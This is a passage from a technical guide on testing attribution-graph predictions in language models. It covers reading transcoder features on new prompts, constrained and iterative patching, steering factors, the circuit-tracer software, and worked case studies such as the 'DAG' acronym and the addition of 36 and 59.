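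The prediction also needs a minimum activation strength, chosen in advance, or any faint activation will count as a success. The feature's activation on the original prompt isn't always a good basis for setting that minimum. For example, the feature that Birardi and Paulo labelled Say "capital" activated far more weakly on its original prompt than on some later sentences.

Finally, the prediction should list the places where the feature must not fire. One of Birardi and Paulo's features, from a prompt about Delaware's capital, fired on nearly every token of most of its test sentences. In "The capital city of Delaware is Dover", its activation was 51.1 on "capital" and 49.5 on the opening "The". This feature would pass any test that checked only whether it fired in the right places.

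### Running the model and encoding the result

The procedure is short:

```
for text in inputs:
    tokens = tokenize(text)
    x = record(model, tokens, hook_point)   # one vector per token
    if hook_point is before normalization:
        x = normalize(x)
    acts = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)        # one number per feature
    for each position after the first:
        save(text, position, token, acts[feature])
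```

This test runs new inputs through the underlying model, because the local replacement model fits only the original prompt. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders encode activations in the same way and differ only in which layers they write to.

Mistakes in this code usually produce plausible numbers instead of an error message. The residual stream has the same dimensions before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP, so the encoder runs without an error on a vector from the wrong hook point. The transcoder's documentation should name the right hook point. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs and feature data, lists a hook inside "ln2", the normalization step before the MLP, for a layer-24 transcoder of Gemma-2-2B. A vector from that hook is already normalized.

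If the hook captures the vector before normalization, the code has to normalize it, as Lindsey and colleagues' pseudocode does. Otherwise the vector may be many times too long. The preactivations grow with it but the thresholds don't change, so features that should be inactive appear active.

It is easy to read an activation at the wrong token. Many tokenizers add a special token at the start of the text, which shifts every position by one, and they split uncommon words into pieces. In Birardi and Paulo's sentences, "Nighthawks" becomes "N", "ighth", "aw" and "ks", so a feature for the painting could fire on any of the four. Saving each token's text next to its activation makes these errors visible.

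In GPT-2, the vector at the first position has an unusually large norm, which distorted some of Lindsey and colleagues' measurements. They therefore put an extra end-of-sequence token before each prompt and left that token out of the attribution.

Before trying any new sentence, the researcher can catch most of these errors by running the code on the original prompt and checking that the activations match those in the graph up to rounding.

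### Readings that depend on the transcoder

The transcoder computes the activation of the "Texas" feature from the recorded vector, and no component of the underlying model holds that number. A researcher who draws a graph with one transcoder and tests it with the same transcoder will therefore see some agreement even if the graph is wrong. Suppose that a graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, and that their encoder vectors point in nearly the same direction. A and B will then tend to fire on the same inputs even if A contributes nothing to B, because both encoders pick up the same information in the residual stream. The prediction "B fires when A fires" would come true, but this would be weak evidence for the edge.

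Agreement with a quantity that doesn't pass through the transcoder is stronger evidence. The model's logits are the easiest to check. If a feature means "about to name a capital", names of capitals should have high logits at the positions where it fires, and the researcher can check this in the same forward pass. Attention patterns also come directly from the model. If a path in the graph runs through an attention head that moves information from "Texas" to the last token, that head should attend from the last token to "Texas" on new prompts too.

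A third option is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a concept that people have labelled in the training texts. Lindsey and colleagues recommend probes for testing specific hypotheses, because the researcher chooses the concept instead of taking whatever the transcoder has learned. If a probe for "the text is about Texas" and the "Texas" feature respond to the same new sentences, the agreement can't be an accident of the transcoder's training. The researcher should train the probe on sentences that aren't in the test. Like the feature, the probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

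Some features closely match a single neuron, which the researcher can record directly to see whether it follows the same pattern as the feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counts a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. Across nine open transcoders, few features in the early layers of attribution graphs met this criterion. Neuron features were most common at or near the token where the model makes its prediction, so this check is mainly useful for features near the output.

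### Activation signatures

Reading one feature on a few sentences is quick, but a graph may contain hundreds of features. Birardi and Paulo automate this with a method called probe prompting, where the probes are test sentences, not linear probes. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five sentences about them, keeping the prepositions, the length and the position of the answer similar. The pipeline then reads every selected feature on every sentence and condenses the results into a "cross-prompt activation signature".

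The signature records how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and whether those are content words or function words such as "is" and "the". It also includes sparsity, calculated as (peak − mean) / peak, which is 0 if the feature is equally active on every token and 0.9 if it is equally active on one token in ten and inactive on the rest. The feature is then assigned one of four roles by the first in a fixed list of rules that its signature matches.

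| Order | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dictionary: detects one word | Same peak token in at least 80% of sentences, with no other peak token |
| 2 | Say X: promotes a coming word | Much stronger on function words, with confidence of at least 0.90, in layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship: active across the sentence | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| 4 | Concept: fires on related words | At least half of the peaks on content words, or no strong preference for function words, or layer 3 or earlier |

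The pipeline sets aside features that match none of the rules. It merges those with the same role and name into a supernode.

For example, the Say "capital" feature, which at first looked like a detector for "is", fails the first rule because it peaked on "is" in one test sentence and on "the" in another. The second rule applies because all its visible activations are on function words and it sits in layer 20.

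To name such a feature, the pipeline searches up to seven tokens from the peak for a content word. It finds "capital" from the strongest peak, the "the" before "capital city", and would find "Austin" from the "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Both words come after the peak, so they couldn't have affected the feature's activation there. The text that follows may also differ from what the model predicted, so the logits at the peak would be a better guide to the name.

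Moving any of the rules' main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But clustering algorithms found between 8 and 13 groups in the same data, so the four roles miss some of the finer distinctions. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they gave incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

A more serious limitation is that the test sentences vary the wording but don't always include a related subject that the label should exclude. One feature, labelled with the name of the painter Edward Hopper, reached 21.4 on "Hopper". It also reached 13.5 on "painting" in "A famous painting is Nighthawks", more than on any part of the title, and 10.1 on "paintings" in a sentence that names no artist. The label "painters and paintings" fits these activations about as well as "Hopper" does. A sentence about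 Monet would help to decide between the two labels, but none of the five test sentences mentions another painter. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near-miss sentences in future work.

### One behaviour, many features

No single feature fired on all twelve prompts that a model completed with "during". This contradicts the simple prediction that the same "say X" feature will fire whenever the model is about to write X.

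This result doesn't show that a graph for any of the twelve prompts would be wrong. A transcoder can have several features for what a person would call one concept, as with the three "Digital" features in the acronym example, and different contexts may activate different ones. A prediction about a group of features would be more likely to hold. But the researcher has to set the rule for which features belong to the group before the test, since a large enough group will almost always contain a feature that fires.

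*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, finds a similar division of labour in arithmetic. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Earlier research had traced this ability to particular MLP neurons, so the team could compare the graph with those findings. They took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs, then read their activations on about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years.

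For each version, the team multiplied a feature's activation by the sum of its decoder vectors and measured how strongly the result promoted each possible end year. Five of the features show how much they vary:

| Feature | Starting years on which it contributes | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
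| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

Reading these features on other years shows that none of them performs the comparison alone, though someone who had seen only the graph for 1711 might have labelled several of them "greater than". Given how the team calculated the contributions, no single feature could perform it alone. A feature's decoder vectors are fixed and its activation is never negative, so it always promotes the same end years, more strongly on some inputs than on others. To promote exactly the years after the starting year, the model needs many features that are active on different ranges. Goodfire suggests that graphs for other starting years would reveal other narrow features like 461858. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably results from how training rewards sparse transcoders, in which case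 the model itself may handle the numbers more uniformly.

The last two features in the table seem wrong for the task. Feature 402486 promotes low numbers, yet it ranked 14th out of 137 features in influence. The parity feature, 399423, ranked sixth out of 146 for the output "20", but it promotes even end years after odd starting years, which doesn't help identify a later year. Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites because the texts that activate it most include the "and" in "pros and cons" and the "or" in "right or wrong". That can't quite describe its direct effect on the output. Its decoder vectors are fixed, so it can't directly promote whichever word is the opposite of the last one, and later features would have to do that.

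Goodfire also found that feature 349410 behaved differently on two sets of inputs. In 100 test sentences that differed only in the starting year, it responded only to 11. In ordinary texts, it fired before many numbers under 30, in timestamps, dates and forum posts. A label based on either set alone would therefore fail on the other. The team calls the reason for the difference unclear and suspects that looking at each feature in isolation is part of it. A simpler possibility is that the feature depends on context as well as on the number, since context varied only in the ordinary texts.

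### From one prompt's graph to another's

A graph describes one prompt, but part of each edge carries over to other prompts. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that an attribution between transcoder features splits into an activation, which depends on the input, and a connection, which doesn't. If feature A has an activation of 4.0 on the original prompt and a weight of 0.5 onto feature B, the edge from A to B is 2.0. If A's activation is 1.0 on a new prompt, the edge should be about 0.5, apart from the effect of normalization. This holds for paths along the residual stream at a single token. Paths through attention heads also depend on the attention pattern, which can change completely between prompts.

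Birardi and Paulo report that the feature sets for prompts about US state capitals had a mean overlap of 0.465, so on average a little under half of all the features in two sets were in both. For paintings the figure was 0.286. The figure for states appears to measure how much the feature sets for different states have in common, though the paper presents both figures as stability across different phrasings of a question. The states comparison covers 1,225 pairs, exactly the number of pairs among 50 states. The overlap between states fell from 0.543 in early layers to 0.293 in late ones, so predictions about early features are more likely to carry over to another state.

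Labels carry over to new inputs less well than features do. Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, which lead to the answers Austin and Sacramento. The two graphs shared 148 features, and 119 of these received the same label in both. These 119 accounted for about half of the total influence in each graph. Another 15 were labelled Say "Austin" in one graph and Say "Sacramento" in the other. These 15 were active before both answers, so they probably aren't specific to either, and "say a state capital" might be a better label. This pair of graphs overlapped more than most, at around the 93rd percentile for US states.

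Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested indirect object identification on a large scale and found no single circuit for the task in any of three models. By contrast, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats circuits as fixed structures in the model's weights, so that the same components identify an indirect object whether the names are Mary and John or Alice and Bob.

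The task is to complete sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Kelly". Franco and colleagues wrote 15 wordings and used each with both orders of the names, so that the answer was sometimes the first name mentioned and sometimes the second. They made 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000 prompts. For every prompt that a model answered correctly, they traced which components caused its attention heads to attend where they did. They then grouped the traces by how many parts they shared.

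In GPT-2 Small, the traces fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Traces from Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, grouped mainly by wording. Neither factor explained much in Gemma-2 2B, where traces from the same template were hardly more alike than traces from the whole dataset.

In GPT-2, when the answer is the second name, as with Kelly, four attention heads mark it as the second item in a pair. That can't work when the answer comes first, so the model relies on more general information about sentence structure. Head 9 in layer 9 is one of the heads that finally copies the name in both cases, but it receives very different signals in each. A researcher who had studied only the Kelly sentence might predict a "second item in a pair" signal on the correct name. Over a balanced set of prompts, that prediction might hold about half the time. Reporting the results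 separately for each name order would show that it holds for one and fails for the other.

Because these traces follow attention heads and don't use transcoders, they don't directly measure how much attribution graphs vary. The amount of variation also depends on how finely one describes a circuit. The groups were sharpest when Franco and colleagues distinguished the individual signals between components, and less clear when they compared only which components took part. The results for GPT-2 are compatible with the example in *Circuit Fingerprints*, because replacing Mary and John with Alice and Bob changes neither the wording nor the order of the roles. The results for Gemma are harder to reconcile with that example.

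*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* takes a position between the two. It computes graphs for the output of a linear probe instead of a logit, using concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs shared a core but differed at the periphery, and the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. If random features are rare, a feature with such a ratio can still be absent from most graphs. To make a prediction about new prompts, the researcher needs to know how often the feature appears, which is easiest to find by computing graphs for a few prompts of each type and counting those that contain it.

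### Firing without an effect

A feature may fire exactly as predicted on every new input and still have no downstream effect. Reading its activation uses only the transcoder's encoder. If all the decoder vectors were replaced with random ones, every activation read from the underlying model would stay the same, and a correct label would still pass every test on new sentences. But the graph's edges would be meaningless, because they depend on the decoder vectors.

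The information that a feature detects may be present in the residual stream without the MLP responding to it. If the MLP responds, other components may cancel its contribution before it reaches the output. Activation readings alone can't distinguish these cases from one in which the feature drives the answer.

An early write-up of probe prompting, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, relied on graph scores and on how stable the features were across prompts, and left interventions for later. Birardi and Paulo then ran them, and swapping just the features labelled with a city's name redirected the model to the intended state capital in only 8.3% of cases. To find out whether a feature matters, a researcher has to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

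## Testing predictions by changing activations

An intervention compares two runs of the underlying model on the same prompt. The first is a normal run. In the second, the researcher changes a feature's activation and lets the effect propagate through the rest of the model. The runs are otherwise identical, so any difference between them must come from the change.

The feature exists only in the transcoder, so the researcher has to change it indirectly, by calculating what the MLP outputs would have been if the feature's activation were different and putting those outputs into the model. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same feature.

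### The procedure in order

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt. Record the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the logits, and encode the residual stream to get the feature activations.
2. Choose the feature or supernode to change, and the token position.
3. Choose the steering factor.
4. Choose the layer range, meaning the layers whose MLP outputs the intervention will set.
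5. Run the model again with the changed MLP outputs in place.
6. Encode the new residual stream, then compare the downstream features and the logits with those of the first run.

The change itself is simple arithmetic. If a feature has activation a and its decoder vector at some layer is d, it accounts for a·d of that layer's MLP output. A steering factor of m turns this share into m·a·d, so

new MLP output = old MLP output + (m − 1) · a · d

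The rest of the output doesn't change, including the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct. For a supernode, the researcher adds one such term for each of its features. If a feature was inactive, its activation a is zero and multiplying it by a factor has no effect, so the researcher picks a new activation v and adds v·d.

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at one token position, so a test of the node should change the feature only there. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used film reviews to score the importance of features in GPT-2 Small at the last token. The features came from a sparse autoencoder instead of transcoders. The scores agreed better with the measured effects when they changed the features only at the last token than when they changed them at every token.

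The feature also has to be active on the prompt, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing, even if it is important on other prompts. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores averaged over many reviews with the effects of removing features from individual sentences. For one of their two classifiers, the correlation was −0.27. It rose to +0.29 when they left out features that were inactive on the sentence.

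For the last step, Ameisen and colleagues add up the activations in each supernode and report the total as a fraction of its original value. In the A-B-C chain, removing A should leave B at 25% and C at 57%. They measured effects on the output across 20 prompts using KL divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities changed overall. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation. KL divergence doesn't show whether a particular token became more or less likely, so testing a prediction about the direction of that change also requires measuring the token's logit.

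### Constrained patching

An edge from a cross-layer feature combines what the feature writes at several layers, so changing the MLP output at a single layer would test only part of the edge. The features in a supernode may also sit in different layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore intervene over a range of layers, using a method they call constrained patching. Leaving out token positions, it works like this:

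```
clean = run(model, tokens)

for layer in first..last:
    new_out[layer] = clean.mlp_out[layer]
    for f in supernode:
        new_out[layer] += (m - 1) * clean.act[f] * decoder[f, layer]

patched = run(model, tokens, with
    attention patterns         = clean.patterns
    MLP outputs in first..last = new_out        # set, not added to
    later MLP outputs          = computed as usual)
```

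Before the second run starts, the code computes all the new outputs from the clean run's activations. It holds the MLP outputs in the range at those values, so the intervention can't change them. Attention heads in the range still carry the change from one position to another, but with their original attention weights. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs compute their outputs normally, so any response there comes from the underlying model.

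A simpler method would be to let every MLP run and add the change to its output at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this because it can count the same effect twice. Suppose a cross-layer feature in layer 1 accounts for 1.0 of the output of layer 2 and 1.0 of the output of layer 3, in the same direction, so removing it should take away 2.0 in total. If layer 3 of the underlying model produces its 1.0 only because it reads the 1.0 from layer 2, subtracting 1.0 at layer 2 already removes both, and subtracting another 1.0 at layer 3 takes away 3.0 in total.

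With the simpler method, the code subtracts 1.0 at layer 2. This removes the input that the layer 3 MLP was responding to, so the MLP's output is already 1.0 lower when the code subtracts another 1.0 from it, and the total reduction is 3.0. Constrained patching sets layer 3 to its clean output minus 1.0, regardless of what the MLP would have computed, so the total reduction is 2.0, as intended.

The excess can compound over more layers. Because this error makes the effect bigger, a researcher who hoped for a big effect is unlikely to look for a bug.

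### Iterative patching

Constrained patching loses the knock-on effects inside its range. Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which keeps them. After changing the source feature, the code re-encodes the next layer so that its features can take new values, then decodes them. It repeats this for each following layer to the end of the range, then puts the resulting residual stream back into the underlying model at that point.

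Each round of encoding and decoding introduces some error, and the errors cascade. Ameisen and colleagues consider iterative patching less suitable for validating a graph because the change is less precise. The method is also circular. Inside the range, the transcoder's features produce the responses, so the method captures all the effects only according to the replacement model. If the graph is wrong about how B drives C, iterative patching over a range that contains both will reproduce the mistake, because the graph was built from the same transcoder. Researchers can still use the method to find out what the replacement model predicts, then compare that with the result of an intervention on the real MLPs.

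### Choosing the layer range

No single range measures a feature's entire effect. If the range ends too early, the intervention misses much of what the features write, and if it ends too late, few layers are left to respond. A range that covers the whole model fixes every MLP output, so the experiment can't test any hypothesis about how the MLPs react.

Hanna and colleagues had to make this compromise when they used circuit-tracer to repeat the Texas-to-California substitution on Gemma-2-2B. They chose layers 16 to 21 so that all the features they changed could have an effect. Their "Texas" supernode has members from layer 4 to layer 20, and a range that ended at layer 15 would have left out several of them. But the model has only 26 layers, so only the MLPs in the last four, layers 22 to 25, could respond. The model switched to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the "Texas" and "California"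 features can control the answer, but it can't confirm any step that the graph places in the MLPs before layer 22.

For a single feature, a natural choice based on the graph is to end the range just before the first intermediate feature in the path. For a supernode spread over 17 layers, there may be no such point. The researcher can then split it into early and late members and test them separately, though the effects will be smaller.

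### Frozen or free attention

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also fix them during interventions, reusing the patterns from the clean run. This keeps the experiment close to what the graph describes, because the change can propagate only through the fixed attention patterns and the MLPs.

Freezing attention hides any effect that works by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Three features seem to mark an option as correct, and activating them on option C makes the model answer "C". But they found that the answer can't change when attention is frozen. A researcher who tested these features only with frozen attention would probably conclude, wrongly, that they don't matter.

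Letting attention patterns change during the intervention gives a more realistic picture of what the feature does in the model, but it also introduces effects that the graph doesn't represent. If the logit for "an" falls when the "accountant" features are removed, the drop may come from a head that now attends to a different word rather than from the path through the intermediate features.

The test is worth running both with attention patterns frozen and with them free to change. An effect that appears with frozen patterns doesn't depend on changes in attention. If an effect appears only when the patterns are free, the feature affects the output through a route that the graph leaves out.

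### Removing, reversing and injecting

The steering factor determines how large the change is, and the formula makes the sizes easy to compare:

| Intervention | Change to the MLP output | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (factor 0) | Takes away the feature's share once | Whether the output depends on what the feature contributes |
| Reversal (factor −1) | Takes it away twice | Which way the output moves under a stronger push |
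| Strong reversal (factor −4) | Takes it away five times | The same, with more risk of side effects |
| Injection of an inactive feature | Adds the new activation times the decoder vector | Whether the feature can produce the effect |

Removing a feature is the easiest change to interpret, because a feature's activation is already zero on most tokens. A transcoder's activations are never negative, so multiplying one by a negative factor puts the model in a state that the feature could not have produced by itself.

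Researchers use negative factors anyway because removing a feature often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to clamp features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output meaningfully. They also often injected features at activations well above the typical level. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original activation.

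Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such factors are necessary because their experiments capture the mechanism only incompletely, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph. Intervening on a limited range of layers could miss part of what a feature does. The feature may also be one of many that contribute to the same step, so the others still contribute after the researcher removes it. Elsewhere in the paper, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that components that were inactive on the original prompt may also switch on and dampen the effect.

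If these explanations are right, a large factor compensates for features and layers that the intervention missed. But a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will also change the output, so a feature that needs a factor of −4 may play only a minor role. Results should therefore include the size of the factor, because an answer that changes at −4 but not at 0 is weaker evidence than a reader would assume from "the answer changed".

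Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the strength of their changes with a rule that other researchers could adapt. On 200 held-out examples, they tried adding 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times a typical activation. They took the smallest strength that shifted a later-layer probe's probability by at least 0.02 on average while leaving fewer than 25% of the outputs near 0 or 1. Using the smallest such strength keeps the model closer to its normal states. They then scaled the strength for each feature, so that features with naturally small activations got a smaller push than those with large ones.

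### A second run without an edit

In the formula given earlier, a steering factor of 1 changes nothing, so running the intervention code with that factor should reproduce the clean logits up to rounding. If it doesn't, the code has a bug.

Some methods replace the entire output with a reconstruction from the edited features, so the edited run differs from the clean run by both the edit and the reconstruction error. Xie and Al-Moubayed separate the two by encoding and decoding the activations with no edit and using that run as the baseline. Suppose the logit for "an" is 15.0 in the clean run, 14.2 in the baseline, and 13.6 with A removed. The intervention lowered the logit by 0.6, and the transcoder's errors lowered it by 0.8. Comparing the edited run with the clean run would show a drop of 1.4, more than double the intervention's effect.

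This baseline is particularly important for iterative patching, which encodes and decodes at every layer of its range. The unedited run should encode and decode at the same layers, because the resulting errors alone can change the model's most likely token.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two effects may not be additive. If reconstruction error has already pushed B below its threshold, removing A can't lower B any further, and the experiment will show no effect even if the graph is right. When the unedited run differs a lot from the clean run, keeping the error terms in place is better than correcting for reconstruction error afterwards.

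### Effects that are certain in advance

Some effects in an intervention experiment follow from its setup. When attention is frozen, removing A lowers B because of the setup, so the informative measurements are those of C and the output.

The range affects how certain the effect on B is. The table applies to per-layer transcoders, with A in layer 10, B in layer 20 and C in layer 30, a steering factor of 0 and frozen attention.

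| Layers held | B | C and the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Falls to about 1.0, but layers 11 to 19 can react and shift it | Can respond |
| 10 to 19 | Falls from 4.0 to 1.0, guaranteed | Can respond: the graph predicts 2.0 for C and −0.6 for the logit |
| 10 to 20 | Falls from 4.0 to 1.0, guaranteed | Can't respond through B |
| 10 to 29 | Falls from 4.0 to 1.0, guaranteed | C can change only through a direct edge from A |

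The guarantee has a small exception. The model normally recomputes its normalization in the second run, so B may not be exactly 1.0 unless the code also holds the normalization denominators fixed.

In the second row, B's fall is certain, but C's depends on how the real MLP in layer 20 responds. Extending the range by one layer, to B's own, keeps the certain result and removes the informative one. (A cross-layer B also writes to later layers, so the longer range would block only part of its effect.)

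Published diagrams often show a percentage on every supernode downstream of the intervention. The drop in the first supernode after the intervention is usually a direct effect, which would have appeared even if the graph had misdescribed everything after it, so several large drops are not necessarily several successful predictions.

C may also have a direct edge from A, in which case part of its fall is certain too. Comparing two ranges separates that part from the rest. Suppose C falls by 1.9 when the range is 10 to 19 and by 0.4 when it is 10 to 29. In the longer range, no MLP between A and C can react, so 0.4 is the direct effect. The remaining 1.5 comes through the MLPs in between, and only that part is evidence about the chain. The same comparison works for the logit if the second range extends to the last layer.

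The distinction also affects the correlation that Ameisen and colleagues found between influence and the effects of ablation. They measured it with a range that covered each feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Because influence includes direct edges, the correlation combines pairs of features for which influence and ablation effects were nearly guaranteed to agree with pairs connected only through other features. A separate correlation for the second group would be more informative about the graphs and could well be lower.

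A test that reports both C's activation and the logit can show whether the effect arrived and whether it came through the predicted feature.

### Software

The circuit-tracer library can carry out the whole procedure. For each feature to be changed, the researcher gives the layer, token position, feature number and new activation, and the library returns the new logits and feature activations. The new activation is a value, not a multiplier, so reversing a feature with an activation of 5.0 means passing −5.0. The library works on any prompt, even one without a computed graph, so the researcher can easily test a predicted direction on 30 other prompts.

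Hanna and colleagues' library uses iterative patching by default, and also offers constrained patching and a mode that measures only direct effects. Implementations may differ in whether the MLP outputs inside the range come from the transcoder or from the model, which is worth checking in the code.

Interventions can also continue while the model generates text. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan and held the "Spanish" features at −2 times their original values at every position except the start token. The model continued in English. This is convincing evidence that the features affect the output language, but the intervention changes so many positions at once that it doesn't test any particular node.

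The choice of model depends on which transcoders are available. Hanna and colleagues list all the transcoder sets below for version 0.5.0, released in April 2026, except the one for Llama-3 8B Instruct. That set became usable with the same version, according to Decode Research's *Releases*.

| Model | Size | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
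| Llama-3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 8B | Per-layer, Top-K |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |

Gemma-2-2B is the easiest model to start with because it runs on the free GPUs in Google Colab, an online notebook service. The Gemma-3 transcoders, part of Google DeepMind's open Gemma Scope 2 collection, cover both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models. However, they require a different backend, NNsight, which is still experimental, runs more slowly and uses more memory. NNsight may also lack some of the default backend's functions, so researchers should check that it supports the patching mode they need before planning an experiment.

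A Top-K transcoder keeps only the k strongest features active at each token. This makes intervention results harder to interpret, because feature B can switch off when another feature becomes stronger than it, even if B's own input hardly changed.

The copy of version 0.5.0 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, comes from a fork of the project. Anyone who wants the maintainers' own code should install it from Decode Research's repository and note the exact version alongside the results.

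Neuronpedia users can intervene without writing code by pinning at least one node in a graph and clicking "Steer". The library's documentation mentions this option only for Gemma-2-2B, although the site draws graphs for more models. Neuronpedia added Gemma-3 graphs in January 2026. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features and show which pairs of features cause one position to attend to another. Testing these graphs' predictions about attention patterns requires letting the patterns change during the intervention.

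Neuronpedia has had its own open-source engine for circuit tracing and steering since August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 hook points that have the same names across model architectures, which should make it harder to record or replace a vector in the wrong place. The team compared the engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability software and found several incorrect outputs in the other programs. A prediction can therefore fail because of a fault in the library, so it is reasonable to repeat the intervention in a second library when the result is surprising.

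## Five circuits followed from graph to verdict

Researchers have tested a few attribution graphs in enough detail to compare each graph's predictions with what happened in the model. The five circuits here complete an acronym, recall an athlete's sport, add two numbers, name a state capital and write a rhyme. They are a favourable selection, since Lindsey and colleagues describe the examples in their paper as success cases, but some of the results still didn't match the predictions.

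### The acronym "DAG"

The National Digital Analytics Group is fictional, so the 18-layer model has to build "DAG" from the words in the prompt instead of recalling it. In the graph introduced earlier, "Digital" promotes the letter feature "say D_", and "Analytics" promotes "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Both paths continue to "say DA_", and from there to "say DAG" and the output.

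If this is right, suppressing a word should lower the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" should lower "say DA_". Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time with a steering factor of −1, using constrained patching and frozen attention. Suppressing each word lowered the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also lowered "say DA_".

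The drop in the letter features is weak evidence, because the words have direct edges to them and frozen attention nearly guarantees the effect. The drop in "say DA_" is better evidence if it came through the letter features, but the experiment doesn't separate that route from direct edges from the words to "say DA_".

The layer sweep tests the earlier prediction that the effect of "Analytics" on "DAG" will level off before layer 13 and then shrink. The features "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" pass the effect on. The effect shouldn't vanish, because the words also have direct edges to the output through attention heads, which can still carry the change. Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature with a patching range that always started at layer 1, and moved the end of the range step by step towards the last layer.

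Some shrinkage is certain, since a range that covers every layer leaves no MLP free to respond. The layer at which the shrinkage begins is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues plot the effect for each feature but give no number for how well the plots match the prediction, and they used a large steering factor, so the sweep is a rough check on where the later steps happen.

The results for the letter features were less tidy. "Say _A" is the supernode mentioned earlier that had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a visible one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues explain that it contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and that it acts on the output indirectly, through "say DA_".

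The factor of −5 looks less extreme when the total amounts removed are compared. A factor of −1 removes twice a feature's original contribution, and −5 removes six times that contribution. If each letter feature contributed one unit, −1 on the six features of "say D_" would remove 12 units, and −5 on the one feature of "say _A" would remove only 6. But the single feature is pushed much further outside its normal range, so side effects are more likely.

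Suppressing "say DA_" at −1 also had only a minor effect on the output. That is harder to explain, because this group combines two of the three letters in the graph. Perhaps the other groups' direct edges to the output make up for the loss. The experiments support the claim that the model handles each word's initial separately, but give much weaker support to the claim that it needs "say DA_" to produce the acronym.

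### Michael Jordan and basketball

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph has two parallel paths to the output, one from the words "plays" and "sport" and one from the name. Suppressing the features on either path should therefore weaken "basketball" but have little effect on the features on the other path.

Both interventions had that result. Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed a group of features between the name and the output that represent discussions of basketball. This also had a large effect on the logit, as expected if the name acts through this group.

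Half of this result follows from word order. The name comes before "plays" and "sport", so suppressing features on those later words can't change any feature on the name, whatever the circuit looks like. The other half is more informative, because features on "sport" could depend on the name, yet they mostly stayed active when the researchers suppressed the name's features.

The label "Michael Jordan" is also imprecise, because the group includes features for other celebrities and features that fire on both the name and unrelated concepts. One responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues included such features if they played the same role on this prompt, which is reasonable for explaining one answer. But the experiment can't show that the model has a distinct representation of Jordan that it would use on other prompts.

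The parallel paths pass the test, though nobody set a limit in advance on how much the other group could change. The graph could also support a stricter test. Suppressing "sport" should lower the basketball and football logits together, because that path promotes both, while suppressing the basketball features should lower the basketball logit and raise the football logit. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce both patterns.

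### Adding 36 and 59

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues switched to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose features show the same structure as the smaller model's but more clearly. The prompt is "calc: 36+59=". Arithmetic lets a researcher test a feature's label on every relevant input. The team ran all 10,000 prompts of this form with two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activation on the equals sign. They then drew each feature's activations as what they call an operand plot, a 100-by-100 grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other.

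| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical stripes | One of the two numbers, whatever the other is |
| A diagonal line | A particular sum |
| Regularly spaced points | The last digits of both numbers |
| A single patch | Two numbers that are each close to some value |

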